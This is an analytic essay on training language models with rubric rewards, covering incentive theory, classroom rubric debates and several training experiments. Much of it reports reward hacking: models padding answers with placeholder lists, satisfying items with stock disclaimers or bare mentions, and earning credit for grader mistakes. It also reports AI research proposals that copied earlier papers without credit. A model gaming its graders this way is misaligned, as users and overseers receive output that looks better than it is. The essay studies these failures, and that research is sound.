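For example, suppose the cost function is $C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2 - 3(t_1 + t_2)$, where the last term represents enjoyment of the work. With no bonus, the teacher puts 2 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 1.5 changes this to 4 units on basic skills and 1 on thinking skills, and a bonus of 3 changes it to 6 and 0. Total effort and test results rise with each increase in the bonus, but the teacher eventually stops teaching thinking skills.

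Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus for the school:

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the school of slightly more effort on each task, $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the size of the measurement error. In the numerical example without measurement error, the best bonus is $B_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}B_2$. If both benefits equal 1, the bonus should be 0.5. If thinking skills are worth twice as much as basic skills, there should be no bonus. If they are worth even more, the school should ideally discourage work on the test.

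They prove a stronger result for a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot. If the job is worthless without attention to detail and the contractor can shift effort freely between punctuality and detail, a fixed wage is best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

The comparison with AI training is useful but loose. A language model has no salary and no aversion to risk in this sense. Its counterpart to enjoying the work is whatever tendency to reason well it had before rubric training. Its two tasks can compete for space in the report, for a limited number of searches, and for influence over the same training updates.

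Coverage and insight may also help each other. Reading more sources improves coverage and gives a model more chances to find something missing from them. In that case $C_{12}$ is negative, and the formula gives a stronger reward for coverage, which would also increase insight. Under the formula, whether rubric training damages insight therefore depends on whether the two compete, which only training experiments can establish.

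Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. An AI developer could train one model with a rubric to collect and check evidence, and leave the argument to a second model trained in some other way. This would protect the second model from the rubric's incentives, but the developer would still need a way to recognize a good argument.

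### Do fixed rubrics have a mathematical limit?

Chen and colleagues make a more sweeping claim in their 2026 survey: rubrics have theoretical limits that better engineering cannot remove. Their main support is a theorem from Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, a method in which a language model writes new criteria for each request. The theorem concerns any finite list of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_n$ applied to all prompts and responses. For every such list, there is some possible measure of true quality $R$ that has no correlation with any weighted sum of the criteria:

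$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,\; w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_n c_n) = 0 \quad \text{for every choice of weights } w_1, \dots, w_n$$

Even the best weighted sum therefore predicts $R$ no better than giving every response the average score.

Suppose there are four equally likely reports and a rubric with one item, which reports 1 and 2 meet and reports 3 and 4 do not. If the good reports are 1 and 3, half the reports in each group are good, so knowing whether a report meets the item doesn't help predict whether it is good. The same construction works for a longer rubric as long as there are at least two more possible reports than items, which is always true in practice.

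The theorem is correct, but it concerns one fixed list for all prompts, whereas developers of deep-research rubrics usually write a new list for each prompt. The mathematics also applies to the possible answers to a single prompt, but there it proves only that the list misses some conceivable idea of quality. That idea could be absurd, such as whether the report has an even number of words. The proof does not show that the list misses the quality a reader wants. The theorem also covers only weighted sums, so it does not rule out caps, prerequisites and other scoring rules.

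Chen and colleagues add that the probability of a fixed rubric matching true quality approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. The theorem does not support this, because it shows only that a mismatch exists and assigns no probabilities to different ideas of quality. Gupta and colleagues are more cautious, presenting their theorems as insight into how scoring can fail, not as a refutation of fixed criteria in practice. Their suggestion that newly generated criteria would avoid the problem is an informal conjecture.

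The argument also applies to alternatives such as a single overall rating, which is a list with one criterion and so always misses some idea of quality completely. Chen and colleagues use the theorem twice, first to argue that rewards based on a single score are inferior to rubrics and later to argue that rubrics are limited. The theorem cannot show which of the two is better. The other limits they describe, such as rubrics' failure to separate excellent answers from good ones, rest mostly on experiments and deserve more weight.

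### What teachers learned from rubrics

Teachers have argued about rubrics for decades, and their experience might show whether these problems matter in practice. In *The Trouble with Rubrics*, Kohn (2006) worries more about rubrics that deliver the precision they promise than about rubrics that don't, although many critics complain about the latter. His reason is that graders can easily agree once they accept someone else's narrow criteria. He cites the education researcher Linda Mabry, who observed that graders agree most readily on matters such as spelling and organization. Mabry also cited research in which students who complied with a rubric got higher scores but produced "vacuous" writing.

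That finding is close to the criticism of rubric rewards, though Kohn reports it only second-hand. Much of the rest of his essay is about aspects of human motivation that have no clear equivalent in a language model, such as the tendency of students who worry about grades to lose interest in learning. More recent complaints are similarly anecdotal. In AACSB's *Why the Rubric Generation Won’t Be Ready for Work* (2026), the management professor Nathan Bennett recalls a help session for an open-ended business paper where students asked about page counts, margins and headings, but never about the argument.

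The best reply to critics of rubrics is *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020), which collected 93 passages of criticism from 27 publications and examined the evidence behind them. With a few exceptions, the evidence was neither direct nor strong, and several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Many also assumed that teachers use rubrics only for final grades. One of the claimed benefits of rubrics has better support. *What Is a Rubric?* quotes an earlier review by Jonsson and Svingby, which concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are specific to the topic and come with examples or training for graders.

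The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, a summary for teachers, adds that the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics to guide students' work in progress instead of to grade it. This part of the defense does not help rubric rewards much, because in the usual training setup the policy gets a number and no advice, which is closer to a final exam than to comments on a draft. A training run also tries far more variations than any student could, so it is more likely to find whatever the rubric scores too highly.

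Panadero and Jonsson are still right to ask for evidence. The arguments above show that rubrics can give good work a low score, but not how often this happens or by how much training makes the problem worse. The lack of strong evidence against classroom rubrics does not show that they capture originality, and neither would greater reliability.

### What better rubrics could fix

The objection about leaving things out has the most complete answer of the four. Length limits and negative weights remove the reward for padding, and sensible weights can express priorities the developer already knows. Items that check connections, along with caps and prerequisites, can handle parts that matter together, but only in combinations someone thought to include. A grader that can search the literature can judge novelty reasonably well, although it will sometimes mistake an obscure old idea for a new one.

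No matter how carefully developers design the list, two problems remain. First, a grader who scores each report in isolation can't tell that a hundred other reports make the same suggestion. Second, if every item names the content it rewards, an insight that nobody anticipated earns no points, even in a rubric with thousands of items. Developers can avoid the second problem by writing items that don't specify the content, but the grader must then be able to recognize an insight without being told what it is.

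## What happens to a model trained on coverage-heavy rubrics?

The most detailed evidence on how coverage-heavy rubrics change a model comes from Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*. Mahmoud and colleagues trained small models on such rubrics, then checked separately whether the grader had applied the rubric correctly and whether answers that met more of the rubric were better.

The main model they trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics written by language models. In each field they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and changed nothing else. Their reference was a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in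 training. The weak grader matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, and the strong grader matched it on 92% in both fields. On a separate set of expert-marked answers, each panel model matched the experts about as well as human graders match each other on similar benchmarks.

### Credit the answer did not earn

If the grader makes mistakes, a policy can raise its reward without improving. Suppose an item asks for three studies that measured grades and the grader accepts two. The policy then learns to cite only two. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared versions of the policy 25 training steps apart. They picked out the items that the training grader had begun to credit in between, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

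With the weak grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise as the small one when trained with the weak grader on medical prompts.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Graders accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part requirement (36%), credited a point that the answer only implied (35%), or accepted a related claim or a general topic match in place of the exact point (29%). Both graders made nearly the same mix of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In roughly one case in six, the answer stated the right claim but lacked the reason, contrast or qualification that the item required. An item about reasoning,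 such as "Uses the first finding to explain the second", therefore achieves little if the grader accepts an answer that merely states both findings.

The damage was severe in a study closer to research writing. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to train the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on science rubrics and tested it on ResearchQA, the benchmark drawn from survey articles. A stronger grader gave the model 67.5% at its best, around step 200, but only about 46% by step 600. Its training reward averaged 95% over the last 200 steps. Late in training, every science answer reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

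Analysis seems to have suffered most. At step 600 the policy met 42% of the items requiring a comparison and 60% of those requiring an example. Yang and colleagues also tried leaving a random half of the items out of the reward at each step, so that no shortcut would work every time. This raised the pass rate by 14 points on comparisons, 12 on limitations and 9 on impact, but by only 4 on examples. These items still check for stated content, so they measure analysis only narrowly.

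A stronger grader prevents much of this, but the one that Yang and colleagues used as a reference costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much the probability of those answers fell under the same policy when the rubric was removed. This gap stopped shrinking at about the same point in training as the panel's scores stopped rising. However, it can only show when the policy has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric, not whether the rubric has the right criteria.

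A grader that accurately compares finished answers can still train a worse model. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) tested pairwise graders on instruction-following. Training with the most accurate one produced a model whose answers included claims that they followed the instructions, but it scored lower than the untrained model on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

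### A higher score for a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues' central result comes from the medical run with the strong grader, where mistaken credit was least common. They compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it graded without the rubric.

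The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column gives the changes for the same policy on HealthBench, whose prompts and rubrics it had not trained on.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
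| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Grader error can't explain most of this reversal, because the same three models gave both sets of verdicts. The policy had improved by the training rubric's standard, and all three models also rated its answers as more complete. The other qualities declined because the rubric gave them little weight.

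The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figure of 78.4%. The graders without the rubric still had instructions that amounted to a general analytic rubric. Two of its five qualities, conciseness and relevance, penalize padding. The graders were also told to score an answer with many points and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions put long answers at a disadvantage. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the instructions, although models rather than doctors checked the facts.

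The effect was also smaller elsewhere. In the science run with the strong grader, the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric. On HealthBench, the panel's majority preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where both grading methods produced a winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder result to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the model had not trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't have affected the quality of its answers. A more likely reason is that its answers to HealthBench prompts had grown less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

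Insight isn't one of the five qualities. It might affect the overall ratings, but its effect can't be separated from those of accuracy and length. The trained model's answers were only about two pages long and cited no searches, so they resembled advice more than research reports.

### What the items paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what each one checks. The table shows how much weight each kind of item carried and how often the policy satisfied it before and after training.

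| What the item checks | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based items** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Something the answer must not do | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
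| Absence of factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based items** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% fits neither group. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the shares are 76.1% for presence and 22.5% for absence. The 90.2% figure slightly overstates the weight on strict coverage because it includes style items, which do not name any content. Without them, the share is 79%.

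The policy improved most on the items that were easiest to satisfy. Success on items that ask for a disclaimer rose by 35 points, and a stock sentence about seeing a doctor can satisfy most of them. Success on items that require the policy to know and state a specific claim rose by less than 13 points.

Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20). Absence-based items had no such correlation with length. The share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many presence-based items an answer met (−0.01). The errors therefore seem to have accumulated because the model made more claims, not because each claim became less reliable, but readers still have more errors to find in a longer text.

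Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They did only one training run for each setup, and they suggest that others test for causation by changing the rubrics' weights or adding penalties.

### Attempts to find the cause

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did so with the same base model and the same medical rubrics. The coverage-trained policy went further in the same direction. Its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and GPT-5.4, grading without the rubric, preferred them to the untrained model's answers on only 3.1% of prompts. On science prompts, it preferred them 38.6% of the time, close to the earlier result.

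Rebalancing the rubric hardly helped. When the researchers increased the weight of the absence-based items, the policy won 8.5% of medical comparisons. They separately tried adding two general items, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct. These were only two of the many items summed into the score, and the policy won 4.3% of the comparisons.

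Changing the formula worked much better. Ryu and colleagues split each answer into sentences and calculated its precision $P$, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. They combined this with the usual rubric score $R$:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An answer earns a high reward only if both numbers are high. The policy trained on this reward wrote answers averaging 3,533 characters, covered nearly as much of the rubric (32.5% against 35.7%) and won 68.0% of comparisons.

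For insight, however, this remedy could be worse than the problem. A sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a rubric item. Suppose a report on school start times scores 0.7 on its rubric, and eight of its ten sentences are necessary and correct. Its reward is 0.75. Adding the remark about attendance, which no item covers, lowers precision from 8/10 to 8/11 and the reward to 0.71. Without the remedy, the remark would have left the reward unchanged.

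*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames adding up rubric items. It evaluated medical answers on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states that the user needs emergency care. Ordinary rubric training of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, raised its main HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria for that case, one of which required the answer not to bury the advice to seek care. Among these experiments, this is the clearest evidence of harm to prioritization.

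The reward already favored superficial mentions of rubric items before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from a harmless paraphrase.

They then kept the wording of every item and changed only the scoring. Giving credit for a group of related items only if the answer met all of them raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Giving one overall score with the whole list in view, the best method in *Rubrics as Rewards*, raised it to 36.7. Both results support the earlier argument that the value of one item often depends on others. But the untrained model scored 54.1, so adding up separate item scores explains about a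 third to two-fifths of the loss.

The paper also concludes that length is not the cause, because answers that were 42% shorter scored only 27.1. That conclusion is too strong, because the trained policy's answers had been about four times as long as the untrained model's, and the shortened ones were still more than twice as long. The test shows that moderate trimming doesn't help, but it doesn't show what a strict limit would do.

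On comparable measures, quality fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing tasks. The researchers do not know why writing improved. In science, where many items demand a derivation, naming an item without discussing it earned nothing. Among graders without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's science answers in 1% of comparisons and another in 90%. The claim that rubric training makes answers worse therefore depends heavily, at least in science, on which model does the grading.

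### Research plans that experts preferred

The strongest result in favor of rubric training comes from human grading of a task closer to research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to write research plans. A language model picked out up to three new ideas from each published paper and turned each idea into a research goal with 15 rubric items. A second model kept the best goal from each paper and its ten best items. The machine-learning set has 6,872 training goals.

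A frozen copy of the untrained model did the grading. For every item, it also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. That part had to:

- meet the whole requirement
- give specific details
- have no overlooked flaws
- justify its approach
- avoid needless cost
- raise no ethical problems
- agree with the rest of the plan

A plan earned credit for an item only if the grader found no violation. Plans had grown much longer in early experiments, so the researchers limited them to 750 words and subtracted a full point, the most a plan could earn, for exceeding the limit.

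Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts compared each pair and had 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plans 70.0% of the time and gave them an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the untrained model's plans. They also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, but this doesn't show whether the rubrics left out anything important.

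| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

The soundness result seriously weakens the view that rubrics teach only coverage. The soundness question was which plan did more to check for confounders and competing hypotheses, and the remark about attendance came from the same kind of thinking. A rubric with no item for that remark might still train a model to look for alternative explanations.

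The experiment did not test novelty, and Goel and colleagues leave decisions about novelty and value to the researchers who set the goals. The rubrics also partly reward agreement with a published solution. For example, one goal was to improve the documentation that tells language models how to use software tools. About half the items in that goal's rubric repeat requirements from the prompt, such as full automation, but others describe features of the published method, such as learning by trial and error. A plan with a different, better method could lose points on those items.

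The model also showed signs of reward hacking. The training grader's scores kept rising, but those of a stronger grader, Claude-4-Sonnet, stopped keeping pace after about step 120. Plans from later in training contained more unnecessary detail. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100, which still lost to the untrained model on clarity and feasibility.

### Why the two results differ

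The two studies agree more than one would expect from their headline figures. In both, training made the output more thorough but also added unnecessary material. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders thought the added thoroughness did not make up for the unnecessary material, while Goel and colleagues' experts thought it did.

The word limit is one likely reason, since it restricted how much a plan could include. The seven guidelines are another. They resemble the two general items that failed to help Ryu and colleagues, but violating a guideline cancels the credit for the rubric item, so the policy can't make up for a vague or flawed passage by adding another passage. In a test on a 4-billion-parameter policy, removing the guidelines lowered the final score from 29.7% to 19.8%. That comparison is somewhat circular, because the test itself applied the guidelines.

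Stopping early also helped, and the nature of the task may have too, since an extra proposal in a research plan is less likely to be false than an extra medical claim. The evaluators also differed. When three frontier models followed the same instructions as Goel and colleagues' experts, their majority choice agreed with the experts' choice with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30. Human doctors might therefore have disagreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel about many individual answers. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know which matters most.

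### Longer reports and original ideas

Ryu and colleagues also tested their science model on research questions. Coverage training raised its ResearchQA score from 48.3% to 64.4%, yet GPT-5.4 preferred its answers to the untrained model's on only 16.1% of prompts. When the reward also included precision, the model scored 58.9%, and GPT-5.4 preferred its answers on 67.1% of prompts. The benchmark gain was therefore a poor guide to which answers GPT-5.4 preferred.

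Studies of agents that write full reports rarely allow such a comparison. *RubricEM* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter agent that drafts its own rubric while planning its research. After 1,400 training steps, it averaged 55.5 on four long-form benchmarks, the highest of the open models tested, but, like DR Tulu's, this average does not show insight separately from coverage. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used DeepResearch Bench, which does score insight. Training with rubrics from a specially trained generator gave better results on every dimension than training with general rubrics or ones written by GPT-5. However, the paper lists comprehensiveness, instruction-following and readability as clear gains for its best system, but not insight.

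Replacing a rubric with comparisons doesn't necessarily stop a model from padding its answers. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system that proposes research ideas, tested a reward for making each part of a proposal better than its counterpart in a reference proposal. The model wrote longer and more elaborate answers, its reward jumped to about 0.83, and training then collapsed repeatedly. With a rubric that scored each proposal separately against the reference, the reward stayed near 0.66, though a stable reward doesn't prove that the ideas were good.

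One training study measured originality, though not the effect of coverage rubrics on it. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), rewarding an 8-billion-parameter model for its reasoning process as well as its final proposals raised originality by 5.3 points. It also lowered the proposals' predicted citation impact by 3.7 points and slightly narrowed the range of approaches they covered. With a different agent design, adding the same reward for reasoning sharply reduced both originality and predicted impact.

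## Do research ideas that score well on review forms hold up when carried out?

The experts in Goel and colleagues' study compared research plans without seeing the results of carrying them out. To test how far such opinions can be trusted, a group at Stanford University asked experts to review research ideas from people and from an AI system, paid other researchers to carry out 43 of the ideas, and then had experts review the resulting papers. The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so its scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. The experiments are still useful for showing how much an expert can tell about an idea from a written proposal.

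### Ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing and gave each ten days to propose a new way of prompting language models. The researchers chose from seven topics, such as social bias, factual accuracy and computer code. For each researcher's idea, an AI system generated one on the same topic, so that differences in topic choice would not affect the scores.

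Style was harder to control. All the ideas followed one template, running from a problem statement to an experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. But the AI ideas were longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902, which may have made them look more thorough.

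The AI system searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. The number depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as duplicates. But each batch added fewer new ideas than the last, which someone reviewing a single proposal couldn't notice.

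Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from, spending about 32 minutes on each review. They gave scores from 1 to 10, with written reasons. The last column of the table is for AI ideas that Si picked by hand from the system's output instead of using the system's own ranking.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
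| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead on novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The small human lead on feasibility could have been due to chance. The experts also did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submissions in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

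Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers still complained about vague proposals, unsuitable datasets and unrealistic assumptions. One could not work out how to compute a weighted sum that an AI proposal required in a step called "Constellation Formation".

The reviewers also disagreed often, even though the form explained what the scores meant. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Comparable figures for reviewers of full papers at two AI conferences were 66.0% and 71.9%. Language models did no better as reviewers, and the best of them matched the experts' ranking 53.3% of the time.

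### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. The researchers named their preferred topics, and the organizers then assigned them ideas at random without saying whether a person (19 ideas) or the AI system (24 ideas) had written them. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. After an average of 103 hours, each handed in code and a paper of at least four pages. Fifty-eight experts, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the projects.

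| Average score | Human ideas, before | After | Change | AI ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. Careless work on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain this, because reviewers rated both groups almost the same on code quality and faithfulness to the original proposal.

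Human ideas finished ahead of AI ideas on every score, but the evidence supports only the conclusion that the AI ideas lost their early lead, not that the human ideas were better. If each review counts as a separate data point, the human lead is significant on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but not on novelty. However, the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent, and when each idea counts once, none of the differences is significant. Neither group scored well in absolute terms. An overall score of 4 on the review form meant rejection from a major conference.

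Luck may also have exaggerated the size of the fall. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 6.00 for predicted effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for the system's 49 top-ranked ideas. The human ideas they carried out had averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 average for all human ideas. Because the early reviews were so noisy, both groups' scores would probably move back towards these averages in a second round of reviews. Even a complete return to the averages would explain only about 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness, and about 0.1 of the 1.04-point difference in novelty.

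The results for individual ideas are more worrying than the averages for anyone who wants to use such scores as a reward. An idea's overall score before execution had almost no relation to its score afterwards, with a correlation of −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ones. For AI ideas, the correlation between excitement scores before and after execution was −0.32. These figures come from only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, and noisy reviews push correlations towards zero. The early scores may therefore have had some value that the experiment was too small to detect, but there is no sign that reviewers could pick out the ideas that would succeed.

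### What the experiments revealed

Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that everything depended on that condition. Once there were results, almost every reviewer discussed them. For example, an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was little better than a basic prompt asking the model for empathy, which no review form could have revealed from the proposal alone.

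Other weaknesses were easier to foresee. After execution, reviewers complained that projects used unusual measures of success, compared the new method only with the simplest alternatives, or needed too much computing power. The proposals included experiment plans, so a careful reader could have caught some of these problems earlier, and a few reviewers of the written ideas had raised similar points. A list of specific items might have helped here, since an item such as "Compares the method with the strongest existing one" would at least have made every reviewer check the planned comparisons.

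A specific rubric item can also give credit for work that is proposed but never done. The AI idea "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" included a study in which native speakers and cultural experts would rate the model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the raters with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. The AI system could add the study to its proposal in one sentence without having to run it, and a coverage-style item asking for human evaluation would have given the proposal full credit. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist.

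Researchers made the same substitution in six of the 24 AI projects and in none of the human ones. This could have explained the whole result, so Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six projects. The AI ideas' scores still fell by 1.11 points on novelty and 1.92 on effectiveness. Researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups, mostly to datasets, models, measures and prompt wording.

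Testing a method does not make it less original, so the fall in novelty scores needs a separate explanation. New papers had appeared in the meantime, but they would have affected the human ideas too. The form may be partly responsible, because its definition of novelty included bringing "fresh insights", and a failed method may bring few. Reviewers who were disappointed with a project may also have lowered all its scores. The change in an idea's novelty score had a correlation of 0.81 with the change in its overall score, so the form may not have measured novelty separately.

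### Asking experts to look for copying

The Stanford reviewers could search for related work, and 80 of the 298 reviews of written ideas linked to existing papers to explain why a method was not novel. But nobody had told the reviewers to suspect copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and told them to presume that the ideas had an existing source and to look for it. Thirty-six were new proposals from the Stanford group's system, and the other 14 were published examples from the first Stanford study and another paper.

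The experts scored each document from 1, for completely novel, to 5, for a method that matched an existing one step by step. A 4 meant substantial borrowing from earlier work. Eighteen of the 50 documents (36%) received a 4 or a 5, and only two received a 1. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the suspected sources' authors, who confirmed the overlap for 12 documents (24% of the total), none of which credited the earlier work.

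One of the copied ideas, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to measure how confident a language model is in its answer. Reviewers in the first Stanford study gave it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for either group, and missed its resemblance to an existing method.

The 24% figure is less reliable than it looks. Most documents had only one expert, who chose three proposals out of five, and experts told to presume copying may see it where there is none. Asking the source authors to confirm each case is a useful check, but they may also be quick to recognize their own work in someone else's. The first author was one of the 13 experts and, before confirmation, gave a 4 or 5 to six of the ten documents he assessed. If all six were confirmed, the other experts found six confirmed cases in 40 documents, or 15%.

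The study also had no human-written papers for comparison, as a peer reviewer objected, so nobody can say how much more often the AI systems copied. Gupta and Pruthi replied by checking ordinary peer reviews of human papers from four conferences in 2016 and 2017, and found concerns of similar severity about 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers. This comparison is unfair to the AI system because the conference reviewers were not told to presume copying, an instruction that was central to the study. Sakana AI, the company behind the automated research system The AI Scientist, has replied that many of the overlaps were missing citations of a kind that human authors often leave out too.

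Expert opinions of the paper itself also varied widely. One peer reviewer wanted it revised and resubmitted, while another rated it a borderline candidate for an award. Gupta and Pruthi's paper later won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025, a leading NLP conference.

Software was a poor substitute for an expert looking for copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 proposals that each copied a single paper. Two language models, a scholarly search system and the plagiarism checker Turnitin all failed to detect the copying reliably unless they were given the source. The main difficulty was finding the right paper, which a grader would also have to do to apply a rubric item about novelty. Graders may well have improved at this since 2025.

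### Ratings, items and results

The Stanford reviewers gave ratings from 1 to 10 with written reasons, which is closer to an analytic rubric, and Gupta and Pruthi's experts answered one narrow question. Because none of them used coverage-style items, the studies do not show that such items miss good ideas or reward bad ones. They do show that a proposal can look good, for example because it has an unfamiliar method and an ambitious experiment plan, without being good. Any score that depends only on the text has this problem, so replacing a checklist with an expert's overall rating would not solve it. The experts' low agreement suggests that the change would also make the reward noisier.

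The copying study offers some support for explicit criteria. Experts who had to search for a source found overlaps that reviewers with a general question about novelty had missed. The experts also often spent more than an hour on one document, about twice as long as a typical Stanford review of a written idea, which may explain part of the difference. A rubric item that required graders to search for the closest earlier method might provide some of the same benefit.

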